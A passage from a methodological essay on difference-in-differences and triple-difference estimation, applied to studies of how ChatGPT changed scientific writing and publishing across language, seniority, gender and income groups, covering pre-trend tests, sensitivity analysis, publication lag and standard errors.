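Sometimes the two biases are equal only for people who are alike in other respects, such as age or field. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that adjusting each DiD for these covariates and then subtracting generally gives the wrong answer, because each DiD averages over the covariates of its own subgroup. If the bias depends on age, for example, and one subgroup is older, the two average biases differ and don't cancel.

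*Conditional Triple Difference-in-Differences* (Leventer, 2025) gives an example with a covariate X that averages 1 in subgroup A and 3 in subgroup B. The treatment effect is 4X in A and X in B. The DiD bias is X in both subgroups, so people with the same X have the same bias.

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average effect | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average bias | 1 | 3 | −2 |
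| Estimated DiD | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The treatment helps A more than B, but the triple difference has the opposite sign. To fix this, Leventer reweights subgroup B until its X also averages 1. B's DiD is then 2, and the triple difference is 5 − 2 = 3. This correctly answers a slightly different question: how much the effects differ between people with the same X (4 − 1 = 3). The problem may be widespread, because 73 per cent of the 66 well-cited applications he surveyed include control variables.

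For designs like Gruber's, Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna replace the two DiDs with three. Each compares the treated people with one of the three untreated groups, after reweighting that group to match the treated people's covariates. Without covariates, this only rearranges the same subtraction. In Gruber's table, the change for married women in the states with the law was −0.023 relative to the control group in those states, −0.062 relative to married women elsewhere, and −0.031 relative to the control group elsewhere. Adding the first two figures and subtracting the last gives −0.054 again. With covariates, the results differ. In a simulation where the true effect was zero, subtracting one adjusted DiD from another gave clearly biased estimates, as did ordinary regressions with controls, while the new estimator's estimates were centred on zero.

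Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna reserve the term "triple differences" for when a person must meet two criteria to receive the treatment, such as being a married woman and living in a state with the relevant law. They note that other researchers use the term for comparing effects between subgroups, which requires different assumptions and estimates something different. The biomedical study is a subgroup comparison.

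### Seven terms and four groups

Liu and colleagues divide papers into those by more and less established authors in four ways. An author counts as established if he or she is in the top 5 per cent of the subfield by number of publications, is in the top 5 per cent by citations, published a first paper at least 15 years earlier, or works at one of the 100 highest-ranked institutions in life sciences and medicine. They run each version once for first authors and once for corresponding authors, which makes eight regressions. With High equal to 1 for established authors, the model is

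AI share = β₀ + β₁ · English + β₂ · Post + β₃ · High + β₄ · (Post × English) + β₅ · (Post × High) + β₆ · (English × High) + β₇ · (Post × English × High) + controls + journal constants + subfield constants + error.

The coefficients β₁, β₃ and β₆ describe differences between the groups before ChatGPT's release. They are the same in both periods, so they cancel out when calculating each group's change. The other four determine how much the estimated AI share rose in each group. The sums below are for corresponding authors divided by seniority.

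| Papers by | Coefficients | Rise in the AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors, non-English-speaking countries | β₂ | 0.095 |
| Seniors, non-English-speaking countries | β₂ + β₅ | 0.095 − 0.022 = 0.073 |
| Juniors, English-speaking countries | β₂ + β₄ | 0.095 − 0.019 = 0.076 |
| Seniors, English-speaking countries | β₂ + β₄ + β₅ + β₇ | 0.095 − 0.019 − 0.022 − 0.003 = 0.051 |

The share rose by 0.022 less among seniors than among juniors in non-English-speaking countries and by 0.025 less in English-speaking ones. The triple difference, β₇, is −0.025 − (−0.022) = −0.003. Comparing the country groups first gives the same result, since the share rose less in English-speaking countries than in the others, by 0.019 among juniors and 0.022 among seniors.

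β₅ is the difference between seniors and juniors in non-English-speaking countries only, because English is 0 there. It is not the overall difference between the two groups. If Liu and colleagues had coded non-English-speaking countries as 1 instead, β₅ would have been −0.025.

### What the triple term adds

The next table shows how much less the AI share rose among established authors in each of the eight regressions. The last column gives the triple term, with its standard error in brackets.

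| Authors and definition of "established" | Non-English-speaking (β₅) | English-speaking (β₅ + β₇) | Triple term (β₇) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, publications | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.010 (0.002) |
| First, citations | −0.005 | −0.015 | −0.010 (0.002) |
| First, seniority | −0.002 | −0.009 | −0.007 (0.001) |
| First, institution | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.003 (0.003) |
| Corresponding, publications | −0.018 | −0.011 | +0.007 (0.003) |
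| Corresponding, citations | −0.022 | −0.021 | +0.001 (0.003) |
| Corresponding, seniority | −0.022 | −0.025 | −0.003 (0.004) |
| Corresponding, institution | −0.019 | −0.022 | −0.003 (0.003) |

Established authors' AI share rose less in all sixteen comparisons. Two of the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.06 in each). Both are for first authors in non-English-speaking countries, one grouping them by publications and the other by seniority. Liu and colleagues do not report standard errors for the English-speaking column, but each figure in it is the sum of two estimates, so its standard error cannot exceed the sum of theirs. Even at that maximum, every figure in the column is more than two standard errors from zero.

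The finding about less established authors therefore comes mostly from the two-way term β₅. For corresponding authors, and for both kinds of author when grouped by institution, β₅ is between −0.018 and −0.022, and the triple term is small by comparison. The triple term is not significant in four of these five regressions, but this does not prove that it is zero. For corresponding authors by seniority, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.011 to 0.005, which includes a triple difference as large as any found among first authors.

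The results are different when first authors are divided by publications, citations or seniority. In non-English-speaking countries, β₅ is close to zero, and established scientists took up AI almost as fast as other scientists. The gap between the two groups appears mainly in English-speaking countries, where it does depend on the triple term.

Liu and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted writing grew fastest among less established scientists in non-English-speaking countries. Their estimates support this, since that group has the largest rise in all eight regressions. But the group could rank first without any triple-difference effect, because working in a non-English-speaking country and being less established are each associated with a larger rise. A positive β₇ would indicate an extra increase for the combination, beyond what the two traits contribute separately. Only one regression has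 a clearly positive β₇. The three strongest triple terms are negative, which means that in those regressions the group's rise is smaller than the sum of the two traits' separate contributions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that status matters so little among first authors in non-English-speaking countries because first authors write the initial draft, where the language barrier is highest, so even established ones benefit from help. They treat this explanation cautiously because they do not observe who wrote what.

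Another possibility is errors in the author records. OpenAlex sometimes merges different people into one profile, especially where many scientists share a name, as in China. A doctoral student merged with a professor looks senior. Suppose that 10 of 100 first authors are truly senior and that merging makes 10 of the other 90 look senior. Half of the "senior" group is then junior, and the measured difference is only half the true one. The same error rate would have little effect among corresponding authors. If 70 of 100 are truly senior, merging would add only about three juniors. Repeating the analysis with authors who have an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers, would show whether these errors matter.

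Differences in field could also produce a triple term, much as in Leventer's example, because the subfield constants do not adjust for AI use growing faster in some subfields than in others. Suppose the share rose by 0.10 in some subfields and 0.04 in others, and status and language made no difference within any subfield. The triple term would still be −0.010 if the fraction of papers in the fast-growing subfields were about 17 percentage points lower for established authors in English-speaking countries than for each of the other three groups.

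### No group without ChatGPT

Gruber's control group had no reason to respond to the law. In the biomedical data, the share rose in all four groups. Let τ be the effect of ChatGPT on a group's share, with e and n for English-speaking and non-English-speaking countries and s and j for seniors and juniors. Then

DDD = (τₑₛ − τₑⱼ) − (τₙₛ − τₙⱼ) + remaining trend gap.

Even if the remaining trend gap is zero, as Olden and Møen's condition requires, the triple-difference estimate still combines four effects, whereas Gruber's contained only one. It describes how the effect varies across subgroups of authors, but it does not remove bias from the estimated gap between country groups.

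The AI share rose by 0.019 more in non-English-speaking than in English-speaking countries among juniors, and by 0.022 more among seniors. Because seniors also used AI, the difference of −0.003 means only that the gap between the country groups widened about equally at both career stages. Treating seniors as Gruber's control group would assume that they could not use AI. Their 0.022 would then be pure bias, and one would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT did not widen the gap.

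The third difference removes the error from a rise in false positives in one country group, provided the rise is the same for juniors and seniors. It does not remove the error that arises when the method detects a smaller share of AI use in one country group than in another. Suppose the true rises were 0.095 for juniors and 0.073 for seniors in every country, but the method detected only 80 per cent of AI use in English-speaking countries and all of it elsewhere. The measured rises in English-speaking countries would be 0.076 and 0.058, and the triple-difference term would be 0.004 even though status had the same effect everywhere.

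The same arithmetic may explain the one significantly positive triple term, which comes from grouping corresponding authors by number of publications. In non-English-speaking countries, the share rose by 0.066 among the most prolific authors and 0.084 among the rest, so the first rise was 79 per cent of the second. In English-speaking countries, the rises were 0.050 and 0.061, a proportion of 82 per cent. If the proportion had been 79 per cent there too, the triple term would still have been 0.005, so most of the actual 0.007 reflects the smaller rises for both groups in English-speaking countries. This cannot explain the negative terms for first authors, because shrinking both rises in proportion always pushes the triple term upwards.

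### Status measured after the release

Liu and colleagues rank authors by their publications and citations in the year of the paper. A 2024 paper belongs to the top group if its author was in the top 5 per cent in 2024, by which time ChatGPT could have helped the author get there. Group membership may therefore be partly a result of the treatment.

This probably overstates established authors' use of AI. Suppose that a tenth of the top group's papers in 2024 come from people who would have ranked lower without AI, and that the AI share in these papers is 0.20 higher than in the papers they displaced. The top group's average is then 0.02 higher than it would be with fixed membership. This bias is as large as most of the differences in the table, and it would understate how much less established authors' share rose. The actual bias should be much smaller, because cumulative counts change slowly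 and two productive years seldom outweigh the output of a career.

The problem is worse in an additional analysis that ranks authors by how much they published in the paper's year and the year before. For 2024 papers, both years came after ChatGPT's release. First authors who published more in the two years had larger increases in AI use, especially in non-English-speaking countries. This could be because prolific authors were more likely to turn to AI or because AI helped authors publish more.

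Dividing authors by seniority is safer, because ChatGPT cannot change the date of a first paper that is already published. AI could still add people to the junior group by helping them publish when they otherwise would not have. The division by institution uses a single 2025 ranking for all four years, so each institution stays in one group, but a scientist can change groups by changing institutions.

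The usual remedy is to measure status before the treatment. Liu and colleagues use status in 2022 when they compare each scientist's highest AI share. For first authors, the increase was 0.023 smaller at top-100 institutions and about 0.004 smaller for every ten additional years of career. It was also smaller for more cited authors. These results agree with the triple-difference regressions. But the increase was larger for authors with more publications, which is the opposite of what those regressions show.

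The conflict may come from using each author's highest share. If one paper in five contains a lot of AI text, an author with one paper has a 20 per cent chance of a high maximum, while an author with ten papers has an 89 per cent chance. Prolific authors would therefore show larger increases even if they used AI no more often. This regression also compares prolific authors with less prolific ones who have the same citations and career length. Assigning authors to fixed groups based on their 2022 publications and comparing average shares would be more informative.

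Membership in one subgroup, scientists who had published AI research before 2023, was fixed in advance, so ChatGPT cannot have affected it. In non-English-speaking countries, the highest share rose by 0.016 more among first authors with this experience than among those without it, and in English-speaking countries by only 0.003 more. For corresponding authors, the figures are 0.012 and 0.007. The difference of −0.013 for first authors is also a triple difference, even though the regression has only one interaction, because the outcome is already a change. AI researchers may still differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how much they program or how fast their subfields adopted AI.

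### Counting the comparisons

The cut-offs that define an established author are arbitrary, so Liu and colleagues tried several: the top 1, 10 and 20 per cent for publications and citations, 10 and 20 years for seniority, and the top 200 and 300 institutions. These checks can show whether a result depends on the cut-off, but they don't fix the problem of measuring status after the release, because they all measure it in the same year as before.

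Running many comparisons also makes chance findings more likely. With eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The three negative triple terms for first authors meet this stricter threshold, with p-values below 0.001, but the positive term for corresponding authors has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 and does not. It is also the only positive triple term that is significant even at the 5 per cent level, and much of it disappears on a proportional scale, so it is a poor basis for a theory.

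The three negative terms, however, are not independent evidence. They come from almost the same papers, and authors who publish a lot tend to be senior and highly cited, so a quirk in the data on established first authors would affect all three. With the alternative cut-offs, there are 28 versions of the triple term, of which one or two would be significant by chance alone. This is a problem if researchers pick the version that gives the strongest result, but not if they choose the main version beforehand and report the rest. The same caution is unnecessary for the two-way term, because six of its eight estimates have p-values below 0.001 and all eight have the same sign.

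Studies that test many outcomes also risk false positives. Lin and colleagues tested 21 measures of style, so about one would differ significantly between Chinese- and English-named teams by chance, even if AI had changed none of them. Their result for word length is more convincing than its p-value alone suggests, because they found it again in each broad field and in the rewriting experiment.

### Men, women and research output

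Subgroups can also be defined by gender. Tang and colleagues (2025) compared how many preprints men and women uploaded to the Social Science Research Network (SSRN) before and after ChatGPT's release. According to *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025), output rose by 6.4 per cent more for men than for women. The comparison is an ordinary DiD with women as the comparison group. Since women could use ChatGPT too, it estimates only the difference between ChatGPT's effects on men and on women.

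Filimonovic and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues do not observe who used AI. The difference between men and women could arise because more men used it, because men gained more from each use, or because something else changed their output at different rates.

The last possibility is serious because the gap has changed before without AI. *Gender Inequality in Research Productivity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) examined weekly SSRN preprints by 21,733 female and 55,099 male academics, dividing the credit for each preprint equally among its authors. Men's and women's output moved in parallel until lockdowns began in the United States in March 2020, after which men posted considerably more and women's output changed little. The 6.4 per cent is too low if that gap was still closing when ChatGPT came out, and too high if projects that women had to postpone in 2020 and 2021 were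 missing from the preprints of 2023.

A triple difference in Gruber's sense could remove such a shock, but it would need men and women who experienced the same shock but could not use ChatGPT. Countries without official access cannot provide this group, because Bao and colleagues found that scientists there used ChatGPT anyway.

Faster adoption need not mean larger gains in output. Kwon and Yang report in *Large Language Models in Academia* that publication rates rose by about 8 per cent after language models appeared. The gain was larger for junior scholars, shrinking by roughly 1 per cent with each year of experience, which fits the pattern of adoption in the biomedical papers. But native English speakers gained more than non-native speakers, the opposite of what one would expect from the growth in AI-assisted writing. Liu and colleagues found that scientists whose AI share rose more also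 published slightly more, and that this association was stronger in non-English-speaking countries. Their estimate again relies on each author's highest AI share, so part of the association may arise because authors with more papers have more chances of a high share.

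## Checking for parallel trends and choosing the treatment date

Researchers usually check for parallel trends with an event study, which calculates a separate DiD estimate for each month or year, including those before ChatGPT's release. How much this check reveals depends on the outcome and on which papers the study counts as exposed to ChatGPT.

### The event-study regression

An event study replaces the single before-and-after term with one term for each period. For the biomedical papers, with English equal to 1 for English-speaking countries, the regression can take the form

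AI share = γ · English + Σ βₘ · (English × Month m) + month constants + controls + journal constants + subfield constants + error.

The sum covers every month except a reference month, here December 2022. Without controls, βₘ is the gap between the two groups in month m minus the gap in December 2022, as in this invented example.

| Measured AI share (invented) | Mar 2022 | Dec 2022 | Jun 2023 | Dec 2024 |
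|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| Non-English-speaking countries | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.190 |
| Gap | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.010 | −0.020 |
| Coefficient βₘ | −0.001 | 0 | −0.008 | −0.038 |

Researchers plot the coefficients over time, with a confidence interval around each. The coefficient for the reference month is zero by construction. If trends were parallel before the release, the earlier coefficients should scatter around zero. If they slope steadily up or down, the gap was already changing. After the release, the coefficients in the table fall below zero, which means the AI share rose faster in non-English-speaking countries.

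According to Roth (2024), economists generally find an event-study plot more convincing if the coefficients jump or bend near the treatment date, because a steady difference in trends cannot produce that pattern. Scientists took up ChatGPT gradually, so a bend is more likely than a jump.

### The monthly figure for biomedical papers

Liu and colleagues plot monthly coefficients for 2021 to 2024. They have 23 coefficients for the 24 months before ChatGPT, because one month is the reference. They describe these coefficients as small and without a systematic pattern, with confidence intervals "largely overlapping zero".

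"Largely" suggests that some intervals exclude zero. This need not be a concern, since about one of the 23 would do so by chance even if trends were perfectly parallel. But the coefficients are not independent, because each one subtracts the same December gap. If that gap were 0.004 too large, every coefficient would be 0.004 too low. A joint test of all 23 coefficients would account for this, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

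A larger problem is that the AI share could hardly change before 2023, because almost no one in either group used a language model to write. The method was mostly measuring false positives then, so the flat line shows only that the two groups' false positive rates did not diverge.

For this outcome, parallel trends is easy to believe even without a test, because the true share would have stayed near zero in both groups if neither ChatGPT nor a similar tool had appeared. The serious doubt is why the groups diverged once AI use began. Earlier data cannot distinguish between language, faster adoption in certain journals and unequal detection of AI text as the cause, because in each case the coefficients would be flat until 2023 and then fall.

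### Outcomes that were already changing

Unlike the AI share, style measures have no floor. Words in scientific abstracts were getting longer for decades before ChatGPT, possibly at different rates in different countries. A pre-trend test is therefore more informative for style than for the AI share.

Lin and colleagues ran an event study of word length, comparing all-Chinese teams with English-named ones in each year from 2020 to 2024, with 2023 as the reference year. They describe the coefficients for 2020 to 2022 as close to zero, but add that those for 2021 and 2022 are negative. They attribute the negative coefficients to early use of ChatGPT for some of the papers published in 2023.

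Another possible cause is that the gap was already widening. Early adoption should make the coefficients for 2020, 2021 and 2022 about equally negative, since ChatGPT affected none of those years. If the gap was instead widening steadily, the coefficient should be most negative in 2020 and move closer to zero each year. Lin and colleagues mention negative values only for 2021 and 2022, which doesn't clearly match either pattern.

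However, drift is unlikely to account for the whole result. The 2020 to 2023 average is centered two and a half years before 2024, so the gap would have had to widen by about 0.038 characters a year to produce the reported 0.094. At that rate, it would have widened by 0.11 characters between 2020 and 2023, more than the estimated effect, and the coefficient for 2020 would not be close to zero.

Xu and colleagues do not report an event study by language group, although their data cover almost three years before ChatGPT's release. Their post-release abstracts appeared, on average, about 1.6 years after their pre-release ones. If non-native speakers had already been catching up by 0.65 points a year on the Grammarly score, that trend alone would explain the reported 1.05 points.

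### Why passing the test is weak evidence

A pre-trend test would probably miss such a drift in the physics data. The gap between the groups would have closed by 1.3 points between 2020 and 2022. The before-and-after change among native speakers alone has a standard error of about 0.7, and comparing two groups in single years would be less precise. The estimated drift would therefore typically be less than two standard errors from zero.

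In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth examined how common this problem is. He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals between 2014 and 2018, and could re-analyse 12 of them. Only one reported a joint test, and none discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out. Roth then simulated steady differences in trends that the usual test would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time.

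His simplest case shows why. It has one period before the event and one after it, measured equally precisely. The event has no effect, but the gap between the groups grows steadily, so the two coefficients are equally far from zero, in opposite directions. If the test detects the trend half the time, the estimate after the event is also significant half the time, instead of the 5% of the time it should be.

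Larger samples make diverging trends easier to detect, but tests can still miss them. In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a joint test on samples of 1,000 detected a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63 per cent of the time. If the test missed a divergence of that size, it would bias the estimate by 0.2 standard deviations after four periods.

Passing the test can also make the bias worse. Suppose the gap would be 0, 1 and 2 points in three periods without any effect, and the middle period is the reference. The coefficients should be −1 before the event and +1 after it. If chance lowers the middle gap to 0.3, they become −0.3 and +1.7. The pre-trend now looks harmless, but the false effect has grown from 1 to 1.7 points. Roth found that in most of the specifications he examined, the bias was larger among simulated data sets that passed the test than among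 all simulated data sets.

Researchers may abandon studies that fail a test for parallel trends before treatment, and journals may reject them. This screening removes some biased studies, but some of those that remain passed by luck. Roth shows that screening can therefore raise or lower the average bias in published work.

Low power is a smaller concern for the biomedical study, which has about 43,000 papers a month, but with that much data a test may detect drifts too small to matter. Equivalence tests address both problems by requiring evidence that the pre-trend is negligible. The researcher chooses a threshold, say 0.005, and the test passes only if the data rule out anything larger. An interval for the pre-trend of −0.003 to 0.002 would pass, whereas one of −0.012 to 0.010 would not, even though it contains zero. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*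 (2023) applies this approach to data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, and concludes that the estimated effects may reflect only differences in trends that the usual tests could not detect.

### How large a violation would overturn the result

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, do not require trends to be exactly parallel. They let the researcher limit how far trends could have diverged after the event, given how far they diverged before it. Let δₜ be the gap in period t that would have arisen without ChatGPT, relative to the reference period. One version of their method assumes that

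|δₜ − δₜ₋₁| ≤ M̄ × (largest change between neighbouring periods before the release).

Setting M̄ = 1 allows the gap to change in each later period by as much as its largest change in any earlier period, while setting M̄ = 0 requires trends to be parallel after the release.

As an example, take the 0.023 from the biomedical study as the average effect in 2023 and 2024 relative to 2022. The study does not report yearly coefficients, so suppose that the gap changed by 0.004 between 2021 and 2022. With M̄ = 1, the trends could have diverged by 0.004 by 2023 and 0.008 by 2024, or 0.006 on average. The true difference between the groups' effects then lies between 0.017 and 0.029. The range reaches zero when M̄ is 0.023/0.006, or about 3.8, which means the trends would have to diverge almost four times as fast as before the release.

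These figures ignore sampling error. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.023 estimate starts at about 0.017. Using that lower bound reduces the breakdown value, the M̄ at which the result is no longer significant, to roughly 2.8. A full calculation would also allow for error in the 0.004.

The breakdown value depends heavily on the length of the periods. If the largest change between neighbouring months was also 0.004, perhaps just from noise, the permitted divergence grows by that amount every month for 24 months.

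| Periods | Largest earlier change | Average divergence allowed at M̄ = 1 | M̄ at which the range reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.004 | 0.006 | 3.8 |
| 24 months | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.46 |

A value below 1 therefore does not necessarily mean the result is fragile. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews and Wikipedia, makes this point about its own values of 0.35 and 0.4. Over the study's eight months, an M̄ of 0.35 allows an average divergence of about 1.6 times the largest earlier monthly change. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports breakdown values of 0.30 for daily Reddit comments and 0.50 for the number of commenters. Readers need to know the length and number of periods to judge such figures.

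Another version of the method limits how much the slope of the trend can change from one period to the next. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that a limit of zero means the earlier trend continues in a straight line. In the example, if the gap was already widening by 0.004 a year in the direction of the estimated effect, it would have widened by 0.006 on average anyway, leaving an effect of 0.017. Allowing the slope to change by up to 0.002 each year gives a range of 0.013 to 0.021.

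Neither version solves the floor problem. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) explains that the first version scales its limit to the largest violation before treatment. If an outcome cannot move before treatment, that violation is tiny, so the method allows only tiny violations afterward. A high breakdown value for the AI share would show that drifting false positives are an unlikely explanation, but it would not rule out unequal sensitivity or differences between journals.

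### A separate test for the triple difference

A triple difference needs its own event study because it allows the gap between country groups to change before the release, as long as the gap changes equally among junior and senior authors. To test this condition, a researcher would interact English, High and each month, include all the two-way interactions, and plot the three-way coefficients. Each coefficient shows the change in the country gap among senior authors since the reference month, minus the change among junior authors.

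In the invented examples below, half the papers are by juniors and half by seniors.

| Change in the country gap, 2021 to 2022 | Juniors | Seniors | All authors | Seniors minus juniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite trends | +0.006 | −0.006 | 0 | −0.012 |
| Equal trends | +0.006 | +0.006 | +0.006 | 0 |

An event study of all authors shows no problem when the trends are opposite, even though the triple difference is biased. If the trends are equal, the DiD is biased but the triple difference is not. The figure in the biomedical study combines all authors, so readers cannot use it to distinguish these cases. Liu and colleagues do not report a separate test for their triple differences. Such a test would be less precise because it splits the papers into four groups, and less informative than usual because the AI share was near its floor in all four.

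### A gain that began before ChatGPT

*Conversion Without Redistribution*, a preprint posted in July 2026, shows how an earlier trend can look like an effect of ChatGPT. It uses OpenAlex records to examine who publishes in English-language journals, comparing low- and lower-middle-income countries, which it calls disadvantaged, with high-income countries. Because it has no data on AI use, it also compares subfields that depend heavily on prose, such as marketing and education, with those that depend on it less, such as geometry and condensed matter physics.

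The preprint's main analysis is a triple difference covering 154 countries and ten subfields from 2017 to 2024. After the release, the number of articles from disadvantaged countries in the prose-heavy subfields fell by an estimated 2 per cent relative to the other groups (coefficient −0.021, standard error 0.038). In a separate event study for this triple difference, the coefficient relative to 2022 is 0.061 in 2023 and −0.046 in 2024. Both intervals include zero, and neither analysis shows a general gain.

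Among the 71 disadvantaged countries, however, those that already published more seemed to benefit more. The table shows how much more their output rose in the prose-heavy subfields for each additional standard deviation of earlier output, in logarithms. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome | No trend adjustment | Allowing for a linear trend | 95% interval after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
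| All articles | 0.064 (0.027) | −0.014 (0.030) | −0.073 to 0.045 |
| Highly cited articles | 0.066 (0.024) | 0.037 (0.035) | −0.032 to 0.106 |
| International collaborations | 0.098 (0.021) | −0.043 (0.030) | −0.102 to 0.016 |

These countries' advantage was already growing before 2022. The midpoint of 2017 to 2022 is four years before the midpoint of 2023 and 2024, so steady growth of 0.016 a year would produce the whole 0.064. Once the regression allows for a linear trend, none of the three estimates is significant.

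The preprint concludes that the apparent advantage disappears, but the evidence is weaker for highly cited articles. The adjusted interval excludes the original estimate for collaborations and for all articles but includes it for highly cited articles, so it is unclear whether the trend explains that gain. The adjustment also assumes that these countries would have kept catching up at the same rate. If the catch-up would have slowed anyway, the adjustment subtracts too much.

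Another result in the preprint has no visible pre-trend. In a sample of 51,840 articles, the share of first authors from disadvantaged countries rose more in communication and marketing than in geometry and condensed matter physics. Relative to 2022, the extra rise was 3.67 percentage points in 2023 (95 per cent interval 1.36 to 5.99) and 2.85 in 2024 (0.17 to 5.46). The differences for 2019 to 2021 are compatible with zero. Participation, corresponding authorship and the share of all authors also show significant gains when the years are pooled, but the interval for each includes zero in 2023, 2024 or both.

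Even the first-author result doesn't clearly fit the timing of ChatGPT's release. Many articles published in 2023 were finished before ChatGPT existed, so any effect should be smaller in 2023 than in 2024. The estimate is slightly larger for 2023, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a larger effect in 2024. The comparison also relies on four subfields that the researchers chose by judgement.

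### When a paper counts as treated

Studies differ in the date they use for each paper and in when they start counting papers as treated.

| Study | Date used | Papers counted as treated |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Posting on arXiv | December 2022 to May 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues | Acceptance by a journal | January 2023 to December 2024 |
| *Conversion Without Redistribution* | Publication year | 2023 and 2024 |
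| Lin and colleagues | Publication year | 2024 only |

When the delay between writing and the recorded date is longer, a study counts more papers as treated even though ChatGPT could not have affected them. The table below shows how much of the average effect remains in a 24-month treated period that starts at ChatGPT's release. The middle column assumes that the effect appears at full strength immediately, and the last column assumes that it grows steadily from zero.

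| Delay | Constant effect | Steadily growing effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 75% | 56% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% |

If the effect grows over time, publication delay adds untreated papers to the post-treatment sample and leaves out the most recently written ones, where the effect is largest. With a delay of about six months, a true average gap of 0.040 between country groups would shrink to 0.023. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because authors can use ChatGPT when they revise a paper during peer review.

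PubMed Central also records when journals received many of the papers. Liu and colleagues could leave out papers that journals received before ChatGPT's release but accepted after it. A larger gap without those papers would suggest that publication lag had diluted the estimate. Using the received date for all papers would not be ideal either, because the published text includes later revisions.

Posting on arXiv avoids most of the delay, since physicists usually upload a paper as soon as they finish it. But the treated period in the physics study covers only the first six months after the release, when few people used ChatGPT. Among preprints from countries with access to ChatGPT, Bao and colleagues' classifier flagged 11.1 per cent of those posted in August 2023, after that period had ended. Suppose that ChatGPT helped with 10 per cent of non-native speakers' abstracts and none of native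 speakers'. The estimated average gain of 1.05 points would then require a gain of 10.5 points for each assisted abstract, more than the standard deviation of 8.30. Such a large gain is hard to believe, so chance or an earlier trend probably accounts for part of the estimate.

Lin and colleagues handle publication lag by counting only 2024 as treated, so 2023 is among the untreated years. Suppose the effect on word length was 0.02 characters in 2023 and 0.10 in 2024, with the same number of papers each year.

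| Treatment of 2023 | Calculation | DiD |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, with 2020–2022 | 0.10 − 0.02/4 | 0.095 |
| Treated, with 2024 | (0.02 + 0.10)/2 | 0.060 |
| Left out | 0.10 − 0 | 0.100 |

Counting 2023 as untreated biases the estimate only slightly if ChatGPT's effect that year was small. When Lin and colleagues count 2023 as treated, most of their 21 measures no longer differ significantly between the groups. They conclude that ChatGPT's influence became detectable only in 2024. Publication lag would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that changed only in 2024. Their data also end on 1 November 2024, so 2024 is the only incomplete year and may be missing journals that OpenAlex indexes slowly.

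Leaving out 2023 is a cleaner solution, because that year mixes papers from before and after the release. *Conversion Without Redistribution* does this as a check. The coefficient for all articles changes from −0.021 to −0.074. The coefficient for international collaborations changes from −0.057 to −0.106, and it is the only one of the paper's three coefficients to become significant. Researchers should report such alternatives, since choosing the date after seeing the data can make an ordinary fluctuation look like a treatment effect.

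### Other changes at the same time

An event study can reveal trends that began before ChatGPT's release, but not an unrelated event that happened at the same time. An obvious candidate is the end of the pandemic's publication boom, which Liu and colleagues suggest may partly explain why the scientists in their sample published slightly less in 2023 and 2024 than in the two years before.

A decline in COVID-19 research could also bias the comparison if those papers are written differently from others and their share fell more in one group of countries. The bias equals the difference between the two groups' declines multiplied by the difference between COVID-19 papers and others. If the share fell by 8 percentage points in English-speaking countries and 4 elsewhere, COVID-19 papers would have to differ from others by 0.58 in their AI share to produce the gap of 0.023. They would have to differ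 by more than two characters per word to produce the gap of 0.094 characters in word length, and neither difference is remotely plausible.

The pandemic is a greater problem for studies that count papers. Lockdowns may have affected education research differently from geometry research, and that difference may have varied between rich and poor countries. *Conversion Without Redistribution* uses a regression with a separate constant for each country in each year and for each subfield in each year. These constants remove shocks that affect all research in one country, or one subfield in all countries, but not a shock that affects education research mainly in poorer countries.

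Journal delistings could also affect the results, because when an index such as Web of Science drops a journal, authors whose universities reward only indexed publications have a reason to submit elsewhere. Including a separate constant for each journal would not fully correct for this if authors adopt AI faster at the new journals. Rerunning the regression without journals whose output changed sharply around 2023 would show whether this affects the results.

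Translation programs and grammar checkers were available before ChatGPT. If their use was spreading faster among non-native speakers, an event study of style should show a drift before 2023. If the tools improved suddenly in 2023 because companies built language models into them, earlier data could not reveal the change. That improvement would bias an estimate of ChatGPT's own effect, but it would be part of the effect of language models in general.

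Comparing sections of the same paper helps to rule out some of these explanations. Liu and colleagues found that the AI share rose much less in methods and results sections than in introductions and discussions. A change in who publishes would affect all sections, whereas a writing tool is more useful in the sections that rely most on argument. The difference between sections therefore supports AI use as the cause of the overall rise. It is weaker evidence about the gap between country groups, which also appears in the methods and results sections.

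## Clustering and standard errors

Liu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.003 for the 0.023 gap between the country groups. A standard error estimates how much a result would vary by chance, and it depends on how much independent information the data contain. The study has two million papers, but every paper from a country gets the same language label. Suppose Chinese universities changed their promotion rules in 2023, and authors there turned to AI to write faster. The AI share would rise across Chinese papers for a reason unrelated to language. Averaging over more Chinese papers would not remove this shock, because it affects all of them.

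Clustered standard errors allow for shocks that papers share. The researcher groups the papers into clusters and lets errors within a cluster be correlated in any way, but assumes that errors in different clusters are uncorrelated. The choice of cluster therefore determines which shared shocks the standard error accounts for.

### How a small correlation adds up

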